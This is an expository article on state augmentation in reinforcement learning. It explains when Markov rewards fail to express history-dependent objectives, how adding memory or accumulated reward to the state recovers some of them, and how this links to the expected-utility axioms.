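# State augmentation: recovering objectives that Markov rewards cannot express

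## When does a Markov reward fail only because the state omits something?

State augmentation is a technique in reinforcement learning and planning for objectives that depend on the past. In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and most algorithms assume that the reward at each step depends only on what is happening at that step. Many ordinary instructions don't fit this assumption. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives two examples. A robot should bring coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not had it yet, and it should serve food only if it washed its hands earlier and has done nothing since to dirty them. If the state, which is the agent's description of its situation, covers only the present moment, no reward defined on it can express these instructions. State augmentation adds a memory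 variable to the state, in these cases recording the earlier request or the clean hands, and defines the reward on the enlarged state.

A Markov reward fails to express some objectives only because the state omits information the reward needs. Adding information to the state does not fix every failure, and a little formalism is needed to tell which ones it can fix.

### Markov decision processes and Markov rewards

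A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Many textbooks also include the reward in the MDP. Keeping it separate makes it easier to ask which rewards suit a given environment.

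A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, while a policy with memory can also depend on earlier states and actions. Either kind may randomise. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$ of states and actions. Because transitions can be random, the same policy can produce different trajectories, and their probabilities make up its trajectory distribution.

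A Markov reward is a function $R(s, a, s')$ of the current state, the action and the next state. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum

$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ below 1 the sum stays finite over an endless run, and early rewards count for more. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84. The value of a policy is its expected return from the start state.

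*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) stresses that much of the appeal of Markov rewards is computational. The return from any step equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next step, so an algorithm can compute each state's value from the values of its successors. Most planning and learning methods build on this technique, called dynamic programming. In a finite MDP with discounting, every Markov reward has an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic. So if every good policy for an objective needs memory, no Markov reward on the given states can represent that objective.

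### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied what a designer can and cannot convey to a reward-maximising agent. They considered three forms that a task might take:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy has strictly lower value;
- a partial ordering of policies, which the policies' values should reproduce;
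- a partial ordering of trajectories of some fixed length, which the trajectories' returns should reproduce.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, whether the task is a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. An environment with two states and two actions provides a counterexample for all three. The task is to use each action in exactly one of the states, which two deterministic policies do and two do not. No Markov reward can make the first pair the set of acceptable policies, rank that pair above the other, or rank the corresponding two-step trajectories the same way. All three fail because a Markov reward cannot make the worth of an action in one state depend on the agent's choice in the other. Markov rewards fail for the same reason in a grid world where the agent should always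 move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

Such failures also occur when tasks are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Abel and colleagues warn that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose. They could test each set because a policy's value is linear in the reward, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality. A linear program then either finds a reward that satisfies all the inequalities or shows that none exists.

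In the two-action environment, changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not help. Changing the states might, but Abel and colleagues rule this out by assuming a finite environment whose state and action spaces are already fixed. In a supplement, they discuss rewards that depend on history and ask whether the state space must then change too, to keep the Markov property. They leave that question open, but if the state space must change, state augmentation is the result.

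### Two matching actions

A small example shows the failure and the repair. An agent visits state $s_1$, then state $s_2$, and then the run ends. In each state it chooses L or R, and its choices don't affect where it goes. The designer wants the agent to choose the same action in both states but has no preference between L and R. So of the four deterministic memoryless policies, LL and RR should both rank above LR and RL.

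Let the Markov reward be $a$ for L and $b$ for R in $s_1$, and $c$ for L and $d$ for R in $s_2$. The next state is the same whatever the agent does, so letting the reward depend on the next state adds nothing.

| Policy | Return under a Markov reward | Return with one bit of memory |
|---|---|---|
| LL | $a + \gamma c$ | $\gamma$ |
| RR | $b + \gamma d$ | $\gamma$ |
| LR | $a + \gamma d$ | 0 |
| RL | $b + \gamma c$ | 0 |

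The returns of LL and RR add up to $a + b + \gamma(c + d)$, and so do the returns of LR and RL. If LL and RR both had higher returns than LR and RL, the first total would have to be larger than the second, so no choice of the four numbers works. This is true even if LL and RR need not tie, because the argument only requires each of them to be strictly better than the other two policies.

The designer can add one bit, $m$, to the state to record the agent's action in $s_1$. When the agent reaches $s_2$, it is then in one of two augmented states, $(s_2, \text{L})$ or $(s_2, \text{R})$. The designer sets a reward of 1 for an action in $s_2$ that equals $m$, and 0 for everything else. This reward is Markov on the augmented state, and it produces the ranking the designer wanted, shown in the last column of the table.

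The bit also lets the agent do more. A memoryless agent that tosses a coin in $s_1$ has to toss again in $s_2$, so the two results match only half the time. An agent with the bit can toss once and repeat the result in $s_2$.

The same pattern appears when verbal instructions are turned into rewards. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) considers an agent that can reach the same state through two different sub-tasks, with an instruction that calls for a different follow-up to each. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot distinguish the two cases, but adding the previous sub-task as an input makes this possible.

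### The general construction

To augment an MDP, a designer picks a set $M$ of memory values, a starting value $m_0$ and an update rule

$$m' = u(m, s, a, s').$$

The new states are pairs $(s, m)$. From $(s, m)$, action $a$ leads to $(s', m')$ with the old probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ if $m' = u(m, s, a, s')$, and with probability zero otherwise. The memory doesn't affect how the environment behaves, but the reward may now depend on it, so the reward has the form $R((s, m), a, (s', m'))$. The augmentation is finite if $M$ is.

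Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove gave a definition of this kind in 1996, and Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, built planning software on it. Under this definition, an ordinary MDP is equivalent to a process with history-dependent rewards if every feasible run of one corresponds to exactly one run of the other, with the same transition probabilities and the same reward at every step. A memoryless policy on the augmented states is therefore a policy with memory on the original states, with the same value. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, use this to convert an optimal policy for the augmented MDP into an optimal policy for the original problem.

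Thiébaux and colleagues illustrate the definition with an agent that is rewarded only the first time it reaches a goal. The goal is false in state $s_0$ and true in state $s_1$. In $s_0$ the agent can take action $a$, which leads to $s_1$ with probability 0.1, or action $b$, which leads there with probability 0.5. In $s_1$ it can stay or go back. Under this objective, $b$ is better than $a$ until the agent reaches the goal, and after that it makes no difference whether the agent stays or goes back.

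No Markov reward on the two original states gives that ranking. If one did, staying in $s_1$ forever would have some fixed value $v$, and going back to $s_0$ would also have to be worth $v$. Going back is worth a fixed reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of $s_0$, so $s_0$ would need to have the same value whether the agent uses $a$ or $b$ there. But the ranking puts $b$ above $a$. Adding one bit that switches on after the agent first reaches $s_1$ removes the contradiction. This gives four augmented states, and only $s_1$ with the bit off has a reward.

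The update rule can use only what the agent observes. This matters most when the memory holds the reward collected so far, because the agent must then observe its rewards after training or predict them with a learned model. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) is about this requirement, which is easy to miss for anyone used to policies that need no reward signal after training.

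In the extreme case, $m$ is the entire history, and any reward that depends on the past becomes a function of the current augmented state. This is why *Reinforcement Learning* can remark in a footnote that the Markov assumption is made without loss of generality. The remark is true but helps little with any particular problem, because an agent with that memory never visits the same augmented state twice in a run.

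### Risk-sensitive objectives

A large family of failures occurs because the state omits one number, the reward collected so far. A cautious designer may prefer a policy that reliably returns 5 to one that returns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function $f$ to the outcome and maximising the expected value of the result. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked whether a second Markov reward could have a return $G_2$ equal to $f(G_1)$ on every trajectory, where $G_1$ is the original return. They proved that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The standard risk-averse utility functions (exponential, isoelastic and quadratic) are not of that form, so no Markov reward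 yields them. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. The exception they discuss fits this explanation. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state and rewards stop at the leaves, $G_2$ can be any transformation of $G_1$ because the state already identifies the path. Skalse and Abate give the exception little weight, because building the reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment and the result would not carry over to another one.

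### Recovering the ordering and recovering the optimum

All these negative results concern rankings of policies. A designer who wants only one good policy often doesn't need a reward that captures the full ranking. Skalse and Abate point out that every deterministic memoryless policy is optimal under some Markov reward. In the matching example, a reward of 1 for L in either state makes LL, which meets the designer's request, the unique best policy. The same reward ranks RR last, below both policies that fail, even though RR meets the request equally well.

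Success can mean recovering the ordering, where the reward ranks all policies as the objective does, or recovering the optimum, where a procedure finds a best policy for the objective regardless of how the other policies are ranked. Skalse and Abate adopt the first, stricter standard, arguing that training in complex environments rarely reaches the best policy, so the reward must also rank mediocre policies correctly. This is a good reason when learning is likely to stop early, since an agent halfway to LL under the reward above may well be playing LR. It is a weaker reason when an algorithm can solve the augmented problem exactly.

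Some well-known successes of augmentation meet only the weaker standard. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction of outcomes. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that the search for a CVaR-optimal policy can be limited to memoryless policies on a state that also tracks past costs. Their result helps find a best policy, but it does not supply a reward that ranks the others.

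### Existence, finiteness and cost

The claim that augmentation "solves" an objective can mean that a suitable reward exists on some augmented state, that a finite memory is enough, or that an agent can solve or learn the resulting problem with a reasonable amount of computation and data. An objective can meet one of these conditions without meeting the next.

Some objectives cannot be expressed by a Markov reward even when the state includes the full history. Another of the counterexamples from Abel and colleagues has a state that the agent never reaches. The only acceptable policy takes one particular action in that state, and a second policy differs from it only there. The two policies produce identical runs, and memory records only what happens during a run, so both have the same return however the state is augmented. No reward can separate them, and the failure therefore does not come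 from anything missing from the state. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a Markov reward on the original states represents a preference over policies if and only if the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility and a fifth, Temporal $\gamma$-indifference. For augmented states, the central requirement is a form of linearity in the trajectory distribution.

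Where a suitable reward exists, the memory it needs may be a single bit, as in the matching and first-visit examples, or it may be unbounded. *Reward Machines* (2020) explains that a reward machine, a finite automaton that emits rewards, cannot express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached a state. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) describes an intermediate case, in which an agent serves several objectives with different discount rates and needs one extra number per objective to track their shifting weights. This memory is compact, but the numbers can take infinitely many values.

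The computation required depends heavily on which memory the designer picks. With ten states and four actions there are $40^{20}$, or about $10^{32}$, possible state–action sequences of twenty steps, so a table indexed by full histories is infeasible even for a problem this small. Brafman and colleagues therefore treat the main question as how to enrich the state as little as possible. But a small memory can itself take a lot of effort to find. Thiébaux and colleagues describe a trade-off between the effort of constructing a compact augmented MDP and the effort of solving an unnecessarily large one, and the right balance depends on the solution method. All of this assumes that the designer can write down what the reward depends on. An agent that sees only the rewards has to learn from experience which facts about the past to keep. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* presents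 algorithms that attempt this by learning an automaton and adding its state to the agent's own.

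## Which objectives can extra memory recover in principle?

An agent can remember at most its entire history. If no history-dependent reward represents an objective, no reward that depends on a smaller memory will either, so augmentation can recover exactly the objectives that history-dependent rewards can represent. Over a finite horizon, augmentation can recover an objective's ranking of policies if and only if some function of the whole trajectory has an expected value that ranks policies the same way.

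### The boundary for finite horizons

Suppose every run in a finite environment lasts $T$ steps. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory and $D^\pi(\tau)$ its probability under policy $\pi$.

Take any augmented state and any reward defined on it. The memory starts at a fixed value and follows a fixed update rule, so the trajectory determines the memory at every step, and with it every reward. The return is therefore some function $f(\tau)$, and the value of a policy is

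$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\tau} D^\pi(\tau)\, f(\tau).$$

$J$ weights each $f(\tau)$ by the probability of $\tau$. The policy affects these probabilities but not $f(\tau)$, so $J$ is linear in the trajectory distribution.

Conversely, extra memory can recover the expected value of any function $f$ of trajectories. The memory holds the full history, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it is $f(\tau)/\gamma^{T-1}$. Dividing by $\gamma^{T-1}$ cancels the discounting, so each trajectory's return is exactly $f(\tau)$ and each policy's expected return is the expected value of $f$.

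The reward can also arrive step by step instead of at the end. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) reward the agent at every step for the change in utility. If $h$ is the history so far and $t$ the new transition, the reward is $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, and without discounting these rewards add up to the utility of the whole run. They point out that a bounded agent may be unable to compute such a reward, because doing so can require complete memory of the past. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has the same difficulty in a model of consumption choices, where the dimension of the state grows with every period.

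The theorem is about how an objective ranks policies, so the objective itself need not be linear. For example, the exponential of the expected return is not linear in the trajectory distribution, but it ranks policies exactly as the expected return does, so augmentation can recover it.

### Flipping a coin between two policies

A practical way to test an objective for linearity is to mix two policies by flipping a fair coin before the run starts, then following the first policy on heads and the second on tails. The probability of each trajectory under this mixture is the average of its probabilities under the two policies, so a linear objective must give the mixture the average of their values. In the resulting ranking, the mixture ties with both policies if they tie with each other, and falls strictly between them if one is better.

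An agent with memory can reproduce the mixture even if it has to randomise step by step. After each history, it follows the first policy's rule with the probability that the coin landed heads, given that history. A memoryless agent usually can't do this, so the one in the matching example had to toss again in the second state.

The table applies the test to a policy that always returns 0 and a policy that always returns 2.

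| Objective | Always 0 | Always 2 | Coin flip | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected squared return | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of returning at least 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the return | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if that probability is at least one half, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Variance fails the test. Both policies have variance 0, but their mixture has variance 1, so a tie becomes a strict preference. Variance equals the expected squared return minus the square of the expected return. The first term passes the test, so the failure comes from squaring an expectation in the second.

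The last objective requires an outcome to have probability at least one half and is indifferent above that, so it ranks the mixture equal to the policy that always reaches the outcome. If the expected value of a function $f$ of trajectories also ranked them equally, then $f(2)$ would equal $\tfrac12 f(2) + \tfrac12 f(0)$. That implies $f(2) = f(0)$, which removes the preference for reaching the outcome. The third row also contains a threshold, but it applies to the return of each run, so a function of the trajectory can express it.

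An objective can pass the test for every pair of policies and still fail the full test, which requires that mixing each of two policies with a third, in the same proportion, never changes how the two compare. The ratio of expected earnings to expected cost is one example. It passes for every pair because a mixture's ratio always lies between the ratios of its two parts. But suppose policy A earns 1 at cost 1, policy B earns 2 at cost 2, and policy C earns nothing at cost 1. A and B tie, but mixing each evenly with C lowers A's ratio to 0.5 and B's only to about 0.67.

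### Infinite horizons

An endless run has no last step at which to give the reward $f$, but half of the theorem still holds. With bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, the return is still a function of the trajectory and the value is still the expected return, so extra memory still cannot recover objectives that fail the coin test.

The converse needs an extra condition. If rewards lie between $-c$ and $c$, those from step $n$ onwards can change the return by at most $2c\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. For the return to match $f$, the values of $f$ on any two runs that agree before step $n$ must therefore differ by at most this amount. When $f$ meets this condition, the designer can keep a running estimate of $f$ and set each reward to the latest change in the estimate, divided by $\gamma^n$ to cancel the discounting.

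The probability of visiting a charging station infinitely often, for example, passes the coin test but fails this condition, because no finite part of a run determines whether the visits will continue forever. Removing the discounting doesn't help. Suppose the sum of some history-dependent rewards converged to 1 on runs with infinitely many visits and to 0 on all others. From any point, enough further visits would push the sum above 3/4, and a long enough absence would then pull it below 1/4. Repeating these two steps forever gives a run with infinitely many visits on which the sum never converges.

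### A comparison of seventeen formalisms

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) place this boundary within a comparison of 17 formalisms for specifying objectives. These include Markov rewards, reward machines, long-run average reward and linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "eventually reach the goal". One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself, they prove whether the first can express the second.

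Three of the formalisms are equally expressive. Each ranks policies by the expected value of an arbitrary function, whose input is the trajectory, a scalar return, or a vector of returns. A function of returns is also a function of the trajectory, because the trajectory determines the returns. For the other direction, Subramani and colleagues encode the entire trajectory in a single return, much as a decimal number encodes its digits. They give each of the $n$ possible transitions a different whole-number reward from 0 to $n-1$ and choose a discount factor below $1/n$. Where two trajectories first differ, their rewards differ by at least 1, and later rewards are discounted too heavily to make up the difference. Each trajectory therefore has its own return, so any function of the trajectory can be written as a function of the return.

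This equivalence is of little practical use, as they acknowledge, because it requires arbitrarily complicated functions and infinite precision. An environment with ten states and four actions has 400 possible transitions, so the discount factor would have to be below 1/400, and a standard double-precision number would run out of digits after about six steps. The designer must also be free to choose the reward. If the reward is already fixed, for example as money earned, different runs can have the same return, and no function of the return can tell them apart.

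Applying a nonlinear function after the expectation gives a different class of objectives from applying one to each run's return, and neither class contains the other. A strictly increasing function of the expectation leaves the ranking unchanged. A function that has flat parts or changes direction can produce an objective that fails the coin test, as Subramani and colleagues prove with the "at least one half" objective. However, any function of the expectation must treat a certain return of 1 and a coin toss between 0 and 2 alike, because their expected returns are equal, while a concave function applied to each run prefers the certain return.

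The two classes can even agree on every deterministic memoryless policy and disagree about mixtures. Recall the task from Abel and colleagues of using each action in exactly one of two states. In the version that Subramani and colleagues analyse, the agent starts in either state with equal probability and then alternates between them forever. They express the task in two ways:

- A reward machine remembers the last action and pays 1 whenever the next one differs.
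- A Markov reward pays 1 or −1 at each step, so that the two acceptable policies have opposite expected returns and the other two policies have expected return 0. The objective is the absolute value of the expected return.

If a coin flip decides which of the two acceptable policies the agent follows, the mixture is as good as either policy under the reward machine, because the agent alternates its actions either way. The mixture ties with the worst policies under the absolute-value objective, because the two policies' opposite returns average to zero.

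Subramani and colleagues consider only stationary (memoryless) policies, because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce no others. This is a serious restriction for a study of memory, but many of the results still hold without it. If a formalism cannot express a particular ranking of the stationary policies, it also cannot express any ranking of a larger set of policies that orders the stationary ones that way. The equivalence between functions of trajectories and functions of returns also still holds, because the encoding works on each trajectory separately.

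A second equivalence fails when policies can use memory. For stationary policies, arbitrary functions of the trajectory distribution are exactly as expressive as arbitrary functions of the occupancy measure, which is the expected, discounted number of times that a policy makes each transition. This holds because two stationary policies with the same occupancy measure also have the same trajectory distribution. In the matching example, the agent that repeats its first coin toss and the agent that tosses again both choose L half the time in each state, so they have the same occupancy measure. No function of the occupancy measure can distinguish them, but a reward machine can, because only the first agent's choices always match.

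### The axioms behind linearity

The coin test is a version of an axiom from economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and imposed four conditions:

- Completeness: any two lotteries are comparable, though the comparison may be a tie.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
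- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A and C is at least as good as the same mixture of B and C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Their theorem is that a preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if it ranks distributions over outcomes by the expected value of some utility function. If the outcomes are trajectories of fixed length, that utility function is the $f$ of the finite-horizon theorem. The axioms apply to every distribution over trajectories, including those that no policy can produce in a given environment.

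A plausible objective can satisfy independence but violate continuity, another of the four axioms. For example, a lexicographic designer ranks policies by expected safety and uses expected speed only to break ties, so no gain in speed makes up for any loss in safety. Subramani and colleagues prove that no real-valued function of policies can reproduce such a ranking, because each level of safety would need its own interval of values, and there are more levels than there are disjoint intervals on the number line. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a separate theory for such objectives.

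The four axioms give a reward that may depend on the entire history. A Markov reward requires a further condition, and three works propose slightly different ones. Bowling and colleagues add Temporal $\gamma$-indifference, which requires that placing a transition $t$ in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. If $\gamma(t) = 1$ and the two futures are equally likely, the agent must not care which one comes after the extra transition. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from memorylessness, the condition that a shared past never changes how two futures compare. It also considers a stronger condition, additivity, which yields a plain sum of rewards. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) uses preferences over pairs of a starting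 state and a policy. One of its axioms, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank plans for the next step the same way before and after it takes the current action.

| Work | Main condition on time | Utility of a step followed by a future $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling and colleagues | Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | $r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, with $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Memorylessness | $r(t) + m(t)\,u(h)$, with any positive $m(t)$ |
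| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Additivity | $r(t) + u(h)$ |
| Pitis | Dynamic consistency | $R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, with any positive $\Gamma(s,a)$ |

They also handle infinite trajectories differently. Bowling and colleagues prefer one policy to another if the first policy's distribution over the first $n$ steps is better for every $n$ from some point on. Pitis adds an axiom that, as $n$ grows, following a policy for $n$ steps before switching becomes as good as never switching. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove their theorems for finite trajectories and suggest a further axiom, Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, for infinite ones.

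If an objective satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and violates only Temporal $\gamma$-indifference, adding memory can make it expressible with a Markov reward. In the task of using a different action in each state, for example, the second action should be $a_2$ if the first was $a_1$, and $a_1$ if the first was $a_2$. The preference between second actions therefore reverses depending on the first action. A nonnegative discount factor can weaken a preference between futures but cannot reverse it, so Temporal $\gamma$-indifference fails. Recording the first action in the state, as in the matching example, makes the two cases different transitions, so the preference no longer has to reverse.

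Pitis describes how to build such a state. Two histories are in the same group if they end in the same environment state and the agent would rank all future policies the same way after either one. Each group becomes one new state. In the matching example, this produces the same two states as one bit of memory. There can be uncountably many groups, even in an environment with finitely many states.

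The table includes variable discount factors, whereas an ordinary MDP has a constant $\gamma$. Pitis shows that for any constant discount factor there is an MDP with the right optimal values, but that it can rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order. In his example of an agent walking along a cliff, a discount factor of 0.9 gives two paths values of −30 and −20, although the path valued at −30 is actually preferred. Memory can also fix this problem if the agent stores the product of the discount factors so far and the designer scales each reward by that product and corrects for the constant $\gamma$. Bowling and colleagues similarly let a designer give the agent rewards that are already discounted.

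One example from Bowling and colleagues needs a correction. An agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more, and the objective is the mean return minus a multiple of its variance. With a large enough penalty, the best policy chooses the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure of Markov rewards here to Temporal $\gamma$-indifference and conclude that augmenting the state overcomes it. This holds for the best policy, which only has to remember the first reward, but not for the ranking of policies. If the penalty is 4 times the variance, always choosing 0 scores −0.5 and always choosing 1 scores 0.5, but a coin flip between them scores −1, which is below both and violates independence. No memory can therefore recover the ranking, although other procedures can still search for the best policy.

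### Is it reasonable to violate independence?

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin but not revealed the result. If it landed heads, the agent gets C whatever it chose. If it landed tails, the agent gets its choice of A or B, and it prefers A. Choosing A therefore makes no difference after heads and gives the agent a better outcome after tails. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* also favours expected utility as a basis for specifying rewards. Experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others show that people often violate the axioms, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. Subramani and colleagues are more tentative. They wonder how much a designer gains from anything more expressive than functions of trajectories if preferences over trajectory distributions ought to satisfy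 independence and continuity.

The main counterexamples are constraints on averages. Suppose a taxi company wants to maximise earnings while keeping expected emissions within a limit. Plan A earns 1 and exactly meets the limit, plan B earns 3 and exceeds it by 1, and plan C earns nothing and stays 1 below it. The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But choosing between B and C with equal probability meets the limit in expectation and earns 1.5 on average, while doing the same with A and C earns only 0.5, so the company now prefers the option that includes B. Bowling and colleagues construct such a reversal and conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their definition of a goal.

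*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion, that the definition is too narrow for living things. An animal must meet several needs to a minimum standard, and the only optimal policy may be a random one, such as foraging half the time. Maximising a single expected reward cannot express this, because some deterministic policy is always optimal too. The paper accepts that an augmented state can handle priorities that change with context, so its objection concerns objectives that only a random policy can optimise, which memory cannot recover. It also cites evidence that dopamine neurons carry many different signals, but this is weaker support, since several signals can still combine into a single objective.

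Much of the disagreement is about whether what happens in one branch of the coin toss matters to the other. The defence of independence assumes that only one branch happens. In a fleet of a thousand taxis, both happen, in different cars, and one car's unused emissions allow another to emit more. The hidden-coin argument is then little help in judging a single taxi. A defender can reply that the relevant run is the whole fleet's, and that a penalty on its total emissions is an ordinary function of that larger trajectory. This reply works when there really is a fleet. A designer who will run the agent once, and still wants a constraint that holds only on average, has to explain why high emissions should be acceptable because they would have been low had the coin landed the other way.

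Some authors question the other axioms or limit where independence applies. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a reward can represent only goals whose outcomes are always comparable and measurable on a common scale, and that some goals don't meet this condition. Pitis uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but declines to argue for any except the one that rules out preferring each of two options to the other. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to randomness that nature resolves before the agent carries out a deterministic plan, not to the agent's own random choices. This allows entropy bonuses, which reward an agent for randomising its actions and violate the usual form of independence. Extra memory still cannot recover an objective that uses such a bonus to rank a mixture of two tied deterministic policies above both, because no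 function of the trajectory can produce that ranking.

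## How does remembering accumulated reward help?

To recover an arbitrary function of the trajectory, an agent may have to remember everything that has happened. But many objectives depend on the trajectory only through its return, such as the probability of earning at least some amount or the expected distance between the return and a target. For these, the agent often needs to remember only one extra number, the reward it has collected so far.

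### A two-step gamble

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability at the first step. At the second step, it chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. The designer wants a return of at least 3. The first reward doesn't affect the state, so an agent that sees only the state has to make the same choice, or randomize with the same probabilities, after either reward.

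| Choice after 0 | Choice after 2 | Probability of at least 3 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Gamble | Safe | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Safe | Gamble | 0.25 | 2.25 |

Randomising doesn't help the memoryless agent. If it gambles with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $p/2$ after a 0 and $1 - p/2$ after a 2, which average to 0.5 for every $p$. An agent that remembers the first payment can gamble only after a 0, and it succeeds with probability 0.75.

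The agent needs the right reward as well as memory. The best and worst policies in the table have the same expected return, so an agent that maximises it has no reason to prefer one to the other. It would always gamble, and would reach 3 only half the time.

### The running total

The running total starts at an offset $c_0$ that the designer chooses, and without discounting, each reward is added to it. In the gamble, the designer can set $c_0 = -3$, so that the agent succeeds if it finishes with a total of at least 0. After the first payment the total is −3 or −1, so the agent still needs at least 3 or 1 more, respectively.

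With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the update after a reward $r$ is

$$c' = \frac{c + r}{\gamma}.$$

The division converts the total into the units of the next step's reward. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the first payment is 2, the new total is $(-3 + 2)/0.9 \approx -1.11$. The safe payment of 1 would now leave the agent slightly short, with a discounted return of $2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2.9$.

Let $G_t$ be the return from step $t$ onwards, discounted back to step $t$. Applying the update repeatedly gives

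$$c_0 + G_0 = \gamma^t\,(c_t + G_t).$$

The left side is the quantity the designer cares about. On the right, events before step $t$ enter only through $c_t$ and $\gamma^t$, while the current state and the agent's future behaviour determine the probabilities of $G_t$. Without discounting, the agent can therefore achieve the same distributions of total reward after any two histories that end in the same state with the same accumulated reward, so it can treat them alike.

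Discounting leaves the factor $\gamma^t$, so two histories of different lengths can end in the same state with the same total but have final results that differ in scale. This doesn't matter if rescaling never changes the designer's preferences, as when the aim is to finish above zero. Otherwise, the agent can also keep track of time. Bäuerle and Rieder did this in 2014 by storing the discounted sum so far and $\gamma^t$.

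The idea of remembering accumulated reward is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, credit D. M. Kreps with outlining a similar statistic for undiscounted problems in 1977. They trace the discounted version, which they call "stock", to Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 work on CVaR.

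### What dynamic programming can do without the total

Dynamic programming works backwards. At each state it compares the futures that the available actions lead to, keeps the best one and discards the rest. This is safe only if the best future doesn't depend on how the agent reached the state.

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) identifies which objectives meet this requirement in undiscounted problems with a finite horizon. Even if dynamic programming stores the full probability distribution of future returns at each state, as in distributional reinforcement learning, an objective must satisfy a form of independence, the axiom behind the coin test. It must also have a translation property, meaning that adding the same constant to every return in two distributions never reverses the preference between them.

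The preference between the gamble and the safe payment violates the translation property. With no reward accumulated, the gamble is better because it reaches 3 half the time and the safe payment never does. Adding 2 to every outcome makes the safe payment better, because it then always reaches 3.

Exponential utilities, which rank policies by $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda G}]$, have both properties. They are risk-averse when $\lambda$ is negative and risk-seeking when it is positive. Because $e^{\lambda(c + x)} = e^{\lambda c}e^{\lambda x}$, past reward $c$ multiplies the value of every option by the same positive factor and cannot change which is best. Marthe and colleagues proved that, among objectives that vary continuously with the return distribution, only exponential utilities and the expected return have both properties. For an expected utility, this means $f$ must be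 affine, $ax + b$, or exponential, $ae^{\lambda x} + b$. The theorem does not cover the probability of reaching a threshold, which isn't continuous, but that objective lacks the translation property.

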